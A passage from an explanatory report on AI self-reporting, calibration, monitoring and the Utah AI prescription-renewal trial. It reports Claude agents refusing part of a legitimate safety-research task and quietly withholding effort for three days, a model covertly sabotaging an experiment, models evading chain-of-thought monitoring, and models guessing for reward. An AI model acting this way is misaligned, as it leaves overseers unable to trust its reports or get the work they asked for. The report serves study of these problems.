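| Description of two situations, model picks the one where its rate is higher | 0.22 |
| The model's own measured results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Exact test questions, model estimates its own rate | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, model estimates the rate for capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

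Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in behaviour. Asking the models about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than asking them about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's self-description mostly reflects general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. An institution would learn more by measuring similar models than by asking a model about itself.

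The self-descriptions were also too favourable. For behaviours that are harmful at high rates, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, but it sometimes did. A chatbot's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

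Training a model on its own record helped only narrowly. The model became better at predicting the behaviour it had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the model's new description partly matched how it had behaved before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models they had learned to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed sufficiently close to the trained model's own behaviour.

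Blandfort and Pawar used public tests, which models may recognise. Some of the most capable models also behaved so uniformly on the longer tasks that there was almost nothing to predict. The researchers suggest that predicting a general tendency may be inherently difficult for a model, because the computation that produces a single answer does not represent a rate across thousands of conversations.

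### What a model can detect in its own processing

Some evidence suggests that models can detect, though unreliably, what is happening inside them as they answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, inserted it while Claude was working on something else, and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. When the inserted pattern was the one for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

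Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, even with the insertion at the best place and strength. They also added details about the supposed experience that Lindsey could not verify and that they may have invented. These two were the most capable models he tested and generally performed best, though Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a confession because it concerns an answer the model has already given. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's previous reply. When he asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the internal pattern for bread before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text. Such an account can also be wrong, since Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

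Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must change when the state changes. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own output. The report must also reflect some internal recognition of the state, but his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

A model's confession can be useful even if it does not come from introspection. A model can discover that a sentence has 11 words instead of 12 by counting them, as any reader could. Introspection matters for faults that the text does not show, such as a guess presented as a fact.

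### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether the model had training in reporting, whether someone asked it, and what the report was about.

| Experiment | Training in reporting | Trigger | Subject of the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's confessions | Yes | Request after the answer | The answer | Confessed to about 74% of misconduct |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Questions after the task | Secret objective in the prompt | F1 score of 0.98 |
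| Lee and colleagues | Yes | The model's own decision | Covert misconduct during a task | Undetected misconduct fell from 56% to 6% |
| Golchin and Wetter | No | The model's own decision | Misconduct during a task | Reports in about 16% of warranted cases |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No | Questions about hypothetical behaviour | General tendencies | Correlations of 0.04 to 0.22 |

Training has the clearest effect. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 the same questions with and without the training, and the model went from always denying misconduct to almost always admitting it.

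Direct questions can also affect whether a model discloses misconduct, at least if it hasn't been trained to do so. Anthropic's *Covert Sabotage* describes a model that secretly interfered with an AI experiment and disclosed this only after direct questions. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that training can partly compensate when no one asks.

A model can also report on a finished answer more easily than on its general tendencies. It can reread the answer and compare it with the instructions, which are still in its context, but the conversation contains no record of how it behaves in thousands of others. The poor predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found are therefore compatible with the fairly accurate model confessions that OpenAI reported.

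It is unclear how much the training and the request each contribute. The experiments used different models, different kinds of misconduct and different scores, so a confession rate of 74% cannot be compared with a correlation of 0.22. A cleaner experiment would vary the training and the request separately, using one model and one set of tasks.

### Confessions in live use

OpenAI describes its confession work as a limited-scale proof of concept, and the published results come from tests. VentureBeat suggests that an operator could automatically hold back an answer or send it to a person when the confession indicates a violation or high uncertainty. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a public chatbot that works this way.

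OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company automatically monitors for misconduct whenever outside customers use the model with tools. It also reports that the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that the model can sometimes escape detection when testers instruct it to. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. Confessions might help, since they also worked in tests where the model wrote no chain of thought, but the card's safety overview does not mention them.

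Confessions do not yet seem able to fully replace reading a model's chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program confessions instead of the chain of thought, it did worse in many cases. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, and confessions may do better on plain rule-breaking. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might honestly report the faults it is asked about but omit those nobody thought to ask about.

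Honest reporting may also disappear when a provider retrains its model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took small models that already admitted failures and trained them on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They ran the same training 20 times on one model, and the resulting versions solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. Changing only how the hardware grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, could move the share of failures admitted from 19% to 85%.

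A control experiment by Feng and colleagues indicates why. They taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it, and after further training the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly after the further training. Behaviour that training does not clearly specify can drift, which is a reason to reward confessions directly, as OpenAI does. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those behind public chatbots, though reporting also varied widely in a model about 20 times as large. A provider would be wise to remeasure its model's honesty after every update.

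A live trial would have to measure how many confessions are false on ordinary questions and how much misconduct they miss. The operator could request confessions for a random sample of conversations and have people read the same transcripts, including those for which the model reported no fault. The trial would also show how much confessions add to computing costs. A confession as long as the answer roughly doubles the text the model writes.

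A confession covers only the model's last answer, so it can also miss misconduct that builds up over a long conversation. If a chatbot slightly reinforces a user's delusion in each of 200 replies, every reply may follow the chatbot's instructions closely enough that the confession reports no violation. The operator would need to request a report on the whole conversation, which is a different task from the one OpenAI tested.

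## Reports of confusion, doubt and hesitation

Most of the problems a chatbot could usefully report are less serious than misconduct. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot "How much can I give her?" without saying who "she" is. The model can guess, but it can also say that it is unsure, ask who the medicine is for, describe the medicine but decline to give a dose, or transfer the chat to a pharmacist. Ordinary chatbots already do the last four, so an operator can count these signals without training a model to report its own problems.

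### Four signals and how to count them

| Signal | Example | What to log | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated doubt | "I'm not certain this dose applies to infants" | The model's confidence in each answer | Share of answers below a chosen confidence, and how many of them were wrong |
| Clarifying question | "How old is she, and what does she weigh?" | The question and the customer's reply | Share of conversations with a question, and how often the reply affected the answer |
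| Partial refusal | The model describes the syrup but gives no dose | Each part of the request, and whether the model did it | Share of requests with a part left undone |
| Handover | The model passes the chat to a pharmacist | The time, the reason and the pharmacist's verdict | Share of conversations handed over, and how many needed it |

Handovers are the easiest to log because the software has to route the chat to a person and can record when it does. Someone qualified has to judge whether a handover was necessary, as physicians did for escalations in a Utah field trial.

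Stated doubt is hard to count because many chatbots add "consult your doctor" to right and wrong answers alike. A classifier that searched for such phrases would mostly measure the chatbot's style. A pharmacy could instead have its chatbot record its confidence in each answer in a separate field that customers don't see.

Being unsure of the answer also differs from being unsure what the question means. A model that doesn't know the dose for an infant should say so, but if it doesn't know who the patient is, it should ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that language models lack a mechanism for estimating which kind of uncertainty they face. A log that combines the two would hide this problem, because it wouldn't show whether the model needed better information about medicines or a better question.

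A partial refusal may not be apparent from the wording of a reply. If a customer asks a chatbot to compare three medicines and it compares two, the reply can look complete. A reviewer or classifier has to check the reply against the request to find such cases.

### What 80% confidence should mean

A model's stated confidence is calibrated, in the same sense as a classifier's scores, if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose the pharmacy's model states its confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and a pharmacist then marks each answer right or wrong.

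| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

Of the 100 answers the model gave with 80% confidence, 70 were right, so it was overconfident by 10 percentage points on these answers. With only 100 answers, the long-run share of right answers could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%, so the overconfidence is probably real but its size is uncertain. The average gap between confidence and accuracy across all 1,000 answers, known as the expected calibration error, is 3.5 points.

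To be useful, the model's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. The model got 879 of the 1,000 answers right, so it would also be almost perfectly calibrated if it put 88% on every answer, but the pharmacist would then have no way to tell which answers to check.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) describes a test of this kind for the software company Verne. Jev is a decision model that sorts each message into one of 77 categories and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. It was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, and 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Its confidence was therefore lower for harder messages, but too high in both ranges. Islam then used 50 labelled messages to fit a "temperature",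 a single factor that rescales all the confidences without changing the answers. This reduced the calibration error by a third.

Jev chooses from a fixed list, and the public dataset supplies an answer key. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a scale for rating how reliable a model seems to people, cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which also have answer keys. In a conversation, one reply may contain several claims with different chances of being right, and someone has to check each one. Results from fixed lists are therefore weak evidence about how likely a chatbot is to be right when it gives a dose and says "I'm fairly sure".

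A model may also ignore an instruction to answer only when it knows. In an example from Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), a model with that instruction gave three different wrong dates when someone asked three times for the same person's birthday. An operator could check for this inconsistency by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, although this would miss a model that repeats the same mistake.

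Showing customers the confidence number may not help them much. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) combined interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151 participants, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. People disagreed about what confidence labels meant. The labels affected how far people trusted an answer, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. A pharmacy therefore has more reason to use the number to decide which answers its staff should check than to show it to customers.

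### When to hand over

A chatbot that hands over more questions sends fewer wrong answers but leaves more work for people. The pharmacy could apply any of these rules to the 1,000 answers above. The costs are based on an assumed $100 for each missed case (a wrong answer that reaches the customer) and $5 for each false alarm (a right answer that a pharmacist checks needlessly).

| Send without a check if confidence is | Handed over | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost |
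|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At any level | 0 | 121 | 0 | $12,100 |
| At least 80% | 100 | 66 | 45 | $6,825 |
| At least 90% | 200 | 36 | 115 | $4,175 |
| At least 99% | 400 | 6 | 285 | $2,025 |
| Never | 1,000 | 0 | 879 | $4,395 |

The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let M be the cost of a missed case, compared with having a pharmacist correct the answer, and let F be the cost of a false alarm, compared with sending the answer at once. If an answer has probability p of being right, sending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M and handing it over has an expected cost of p × F. Handing over is cheaper when

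p < M / (M + F)

With M = $100 and F = $5, the threshold is about 95%, so only the answers with 99% confidence should go out unchecked. If a missed case cost $10, the threshold would be 67%, and the cheapest rule would be to hand over only the answers with 60% confidence.

The formula requires the real probability that an answer is right, so poor calibration can be expensive. Suppose a missed case costs $1,000, which raises the threshold to 99.5%, and the chatbot's confidence is only as reliable as Jev's. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 clear the threshold, but 25 of every 1,000 are wrong. Sending all 1,000 would cost $25,000 in missed cases, while checking them all would cost $4,875 in false alarms.

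### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know".

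Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, with 24 false statements. The second ranks higher, though the first would be safer to use in a pharmacy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight prominent tests graded this way, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, a programming test.

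Deducting points for errors would change the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (k + 1). This is the pharmacy's formula with M = k and F = 1. With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. A penalty of one point would reduce the guessing model's score from 76 to 52.

Kalai and colleagues want the organisations behind existing tests to change the scoring, because those tests dominate the leaderboards. They think adding more hallucination tests would not solve the problem. Progress on changing the tests looks slow. A Naru News explainer, last checked in October 2026, still cites an OpenAI table that lists nine of ten widely used tests as giving no credit for "I don't know".

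Better tests would not remove every incentive for models to sound confident. Training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are right, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer answers that match their own views. Providers can also reward doubt directly, as OpenAI does in its confession training.

Kalai and colleagues identify an incentive, but they don't establish how much of a public chatbot's overconfidence comes from it. A provider could find out by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalizing only one of them for errors.

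### How often a model stops to ask

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude does this in Claude Code, a programming agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as write). Across 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic JS.

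Many of these stops had little to do with confusion. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
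| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about a vague request, so the total number of questions greatly overstates how often Claude was confused about what someone meant. When people interrupted to supply missing context, Claude had perhaps failed to ask a question it should have asked. A pharmacy could look for possible missed questions in its transcripts by counting corrections such as "No, it's for my baby".

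Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Experienced users also supervise Claude differently from new users. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but were more likely to let it act without approving each step. Interruptions could therefore rise because a larger share of users are experienced, even if the model has not changed.

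Tests with deliberately ambiguous requests can show whether a model asks for clarification when it needs to. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes such a test for programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 clarifying turns, GPT-5 0.70 and GPT-4o 1.26. The best model had a success rate of only about 30% on requests with one ambiguity and about 8% on requests with two. These are older models, but the results show why a count of the questions a model asks in ordinary use should be reported with a figure for the questions it failed to ask.

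An assistant can ask too many questions. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes a balance between pausing so often that an agent loses most of its usefulness and always continuing, which risks misreading what the user wanted. The handover formula applies here too, with M as the harm from a wrong guess and F as the burden of an unnecessary question. Asking a baby's weight before giving a dose is easy to justify because answering takes the customer a few seconds.

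### Refusals that nobody noticed for three days

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a case in which agents declined part of a task and wrote down their decision, but still went unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, researchers had asked several Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitoring systems but would make a model misaligned, meaning it would act against its makers' intentions. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their data to an automatic scoring system.

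One agent became concerned that it was helping to evade safety monitoring. Although it recognised the work as legitimate research, it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents then did the same. The researchers were mainly following the scores, the data and the agents' summaries, and the scores looked normal. Three days later, somebody wondered why progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the refusals.

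The agents reported their decision and the reason for it in plain language, but the researchers had no alert attached to the notebook, and the scores did not show that the agents had dropped the search for new techniques. If the agents had been required to list any part of the task they were not attempting, and each entry had alerted a person, the researchers could have learned of the first refusal the same day, provided the agents filled in the list.

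Anthropic was troubled that the agents had withheld effort on safety research without anyone noticing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that silent underperformance could become dangerous, but he thinks Claude needs the freedom to refuse openly, and he questions whether Anthropic should want Claude to invent new ways of making models misaligned. This matters for monitoring because models trained never to refuse might still leave work undone and no longer write down why.

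### Confusion the model does not detect

A notebook or a confidence field is useless if the model does not detect its own confusion. Naru News describes Anthropic's research on how this can happen. In the model Anthropic studied, an internal circuit for "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. When the model recognised a name but lacked the answer, the signal could still switch off the circuit, and the model made something up. If the names of medicines have the same effect, a chatbot may be more likely to invent a dose for a well-known medicine than for one it has never encountered.

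Training a model to report honestly does not remove this limit, because OpenAI found that most of its model's missed confessions came from confusion. The operator has to look for these errors among the answers that carried no signal. If a pharmacist reads a random sample of 300 confident answers and finds no errors, the error rate among confident answers could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. If a wrong dose occurs once in 20,000 confident answers, the pharmacist would need to read about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

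### More reports than people can read

Having a model report smaller doubts catches more errors only if someone reads the reports. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 2,000 questions a day and passes every answer with less than 99% confidence to a pharmacist. At the rates in the earlier example, it would pass on 800 answers a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five pharmacists.

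If only one pharmacist is available, they can check 160 of the 800 answers. Those 160 would include about 88 wrong answers if the pharmacist started with the lowest-confidence ones, compared with about 46 if they checked in random order. Either way, the other 640 customers would have to wait or receive an unchecked answer. The pharmacy might do better to stop the chatbot from answering some kinds of question.

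Filtering the reports is another option, but filters also discard true cases. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's staff read about 50 cases a week from the automated system that monitors the company's own use of its models. A second round of filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 before anyone reads them, but in two of the categories Anthropic tested, it also removed most of the true cases. If it removed them at random, a recurring problem would still reach a reader eventually. Mowshowitz is more concerned that the losses follow a pattern and that the same kind of problem could be filtered out every time.

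## A field trial in Utah that combines the methods

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which a chatbot run by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Under Doctronic's contract with the state, physicians review every case at first and a sample later, the chatbot escalates difficult requests, the company logs each decision, and the state receives a monthly report. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend specific rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, suspended enforcement of the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals.

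### What the chatbot may do

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, limits the chatbot to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The chatbot may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. An attached list names 192 permitted drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

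A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
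4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The chatbot either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

The system must escalate when a case falls outside medical guidelines, is too complex or involves conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic physician. These two routes can catch confusion that the chatbot does not detect. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients paid $4 per renewal and could have a free video visit with a physician if the chatbot did not clear their request.

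### The three phases

Published accounts disagree about how much the physicians review. Medical Economics reported that they would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the chatbot could act alone in that class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement contradicts both:

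| Phase | Cases | Share reviewed | Timing of the review |
|---|---|---:|---|
| One | First 250 patients | 100% | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | 100% | Afterwards |
| Three | All later renewals | 5% to 10% | Monthly |

The state described the same sequence when it wrote to the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises it on regulating physicians. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), clinicians in phase two must review prescriptions soon after the chatbot issues them, and random sampling begins only in phase three.

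Reviewing renewals for the first 250 patients, instead of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, makes the first check much smaller. The list has nine classes, so checking 250 renewals in each would take 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement, the first 250 patients might include only a few who take blood thinners. A patient with three prescriptions counts only once, so physicians may review more than 250 decisions.

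In phase three, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year. The agreement provides for a language model to check every conversation, the way a provider runs a classifier over all its traffic.

The agreement names the measures that Doctronic must report in each phase, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the chatbot, but sets no pass marks. The state says only that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. Utah did set pass marks in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs an agreement rate above 98% over its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and above 99% over the next 1,000 (at most nine).

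### What the state receives each month

Doctronic's monthly report must contain:

- the number of renewal requests the system accepted and the number it denied;
- how many of each a physician reviewed, with separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials;
- trends and observations from the company's own physicians;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without details that identify the patient;
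- user complaints, analyses of the system's impact and anything else the state requests.

The company must also report the results for each phase and any case it learns of in which a renewal harmed a patient. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must give the state a final report on injuries, complaints and lawsuits.

Separate agreement rates are useful because a single rate could hide dangerous errors. If the chatbot denied half of all requests and was always right to deny them, one in ten of its approvals could be unsuitable and it would still agree with physicians 95% of the time. The random excerpts let state officials see how the chatbot questions patients, though Doctronic prepares the excerpts.

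About three months into the trial, the state had received two reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, describes them as substantially compliant. The state and the company had agreed to collect basic safety data first and add economic and public-health results later.

### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate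 in 97% of the cases where the chatbot recommended it. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

These percentages have different denominators. The 91% and 97% are shares of the recommended renewals. The 69% is a share of physicians' reviews of escalated cases, according to the state's wording as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), so it does not mean that 69% of physicians approved of the system. If each escalated case had one review, 100 requests would divide as follows:

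| Chatbot's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---:|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 9 |

The 97% figure overstates the chatbot's performance because the second physician apparently reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. If a second physician had checked all 72 renewals and independently questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83%. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard that Utah later set for Legion, although Legion's system handles a much narrower range of drugs.

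The table can also be used to measure how accurately the chatbot escalated requests. The first physicians wanted more information in about 26 of 100 requests, counting the 19 appropriate escalations and the 6 or 7 recommendations they questioned. The chatbot escalated 19 of those 26, a sensitivity of about 75%. If only the two renewals that neither physician approved count as misses, sensitivity rises to about 90%. Precision, the share of escalations that were appropriate, was 69%.

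In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said Doctronic had been too cautious so far, which is only partly right. The first physicians judged that the chatbot escalated about 9 requests needlessly, but also that it recommended 6 or 7 renewals too readily. The second physicians' opinions reduce the number of renewals recommended too readily to 2, and the case for calling the chatbot overcautious depends largely on those opinions.

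The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with the chatbot as often as with each other, but gives no figures. To test this, two physicians would have to judge the same ordinary cases independently. In the published results, a second physician reviewed only cases that the first had found doubtful, and the two disagreed on about two thirds of them.

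The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The company wants permission to renew prescriptions without them, so it benefits when they agree with the chatbot. The state has begun an independent review of the data. News reports of the results give no case numbers, so the margin of error is unclear. If 180 of 250 requests had been recommended for renewal, the 95% interval for the first physician's agreement would run from about 86% to 94%.

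### How much 250 clean cases would prove

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its system and a physician disagreed, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

If physicians find no serious errors in the 250 cases of phase one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. If they also find none in the next 1,000, the limit falls to 0.24%. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could still make up to 240 serious errors a year. If 25 of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, finding no serious errors in their cases would rule out only error rates above about 11% among those patients.

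These limits apply only if the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates needlessly. This would help patients waiting for a routine medicine, but the chatbot might also approve some of the 19 requests in every 100 that it now rightly escalates. Physicians would have to review new cases to find out, because the old ones date from before the change.

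The monthly sample in phase three is weak protection against rare errors. If Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, it will make about 12 in a year. Physicians who review 5% of renewals have a 46% chance of seeing at least one of those errors during the year, and the chance rises to 72% if they review 10%. A stratified sample that favoured high-risk drugs would improve their chances.

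### Information missing from the conversation

A physician reviewing a case can notice that the chatbot forgot to ask about side effects, but will find it much harder to notice a relevant fact that is missing from both the patient's answers and the pharmacy database. If the chatbot and the physician both rely on those two sources, they can agree on a renewal that is wrong. For example, a patient who renews an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. In May 2026, a memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed what a full health record might add: laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, reactions to drugs and notes from recent hospital stays.

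The memo acknowledges that this information matters most in the long-term care that the chatbot handles, but argues that it is often missing in ordinary practice too. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve refills in batches with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can also issue an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the customer and that an emergency doctor can examine the patient.

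The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record, or see the patient by video, before any renewal. It decided against this partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and many of them might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason when they decline.

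One argument in the memo for this weaker rule is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results before it renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Patients taking these drugs would answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. They would also need a physician visit after about 90 days. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state has since confirmed that it removed one drug.

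Even a complete record of the renewal would not show what happened to the patient afterwards. Doctronic has to report the injuries it knows about, but a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital with no connection to the company. The state planned to collect most outcome data in the later phases. To learn whether the chatbot is as safe as a doctor's office, researchers would have to follow its patients through hospital and pharmacy records and compare them with similar patients who renewed the usual way. The comparison should include people who stopped taking a medicine because they could not get it renewed, since reducing that harm is one of the trial's aims.

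### The dispute over the trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a 20 April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the chatbot was in use. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who skip it can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Board chair Alan Smith told Perrone that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

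The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the Board to review agreement rates and escalation data as they became available. This reasonably defends phase one, but much of the objection concerns what happens when physicians stop checking each prescription in advance.

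The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made that objection in June, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that a system is safe to act on its own. It called for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before Utah allows this. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. The consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) feared that supervising physicians would approve the system's recommendations without properly reviewing them.

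Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations needless, which suggests they did not approve everything automatically. But these figures do not show how many faulty recommendations they accepted. The state could measure this by asking some physicians to decide cases without seeing the chatbot's recommendation, or by mixing in test cases with known errors and counting how many the physicians catch.

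Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a more favourable view of the trial but criticised how Utah had planned to evaluate it. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her March commentary. She said that evidence from before the launch was limited and that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. She also worried that patients would lose the check-ups that doctors schedule when a prescription expires, and noted that the company's terms disclaimed liability. The state has since published results, begun the independent review and had the terms changed to clarify liability.

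The state can no longer gather the evidence that was missing before the launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) describes a pattern in which companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and promise to study performance after launch.

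In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one and that the state had formed a joint working group with the Board. Utah does not appear to have announced a move to phase two or published further results since. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 months. That month, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four companies with pilots in the state's programme: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The state has asked the Board to help it evaluate about 40 further proposals.

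## What an audit log records, and who may inspect it

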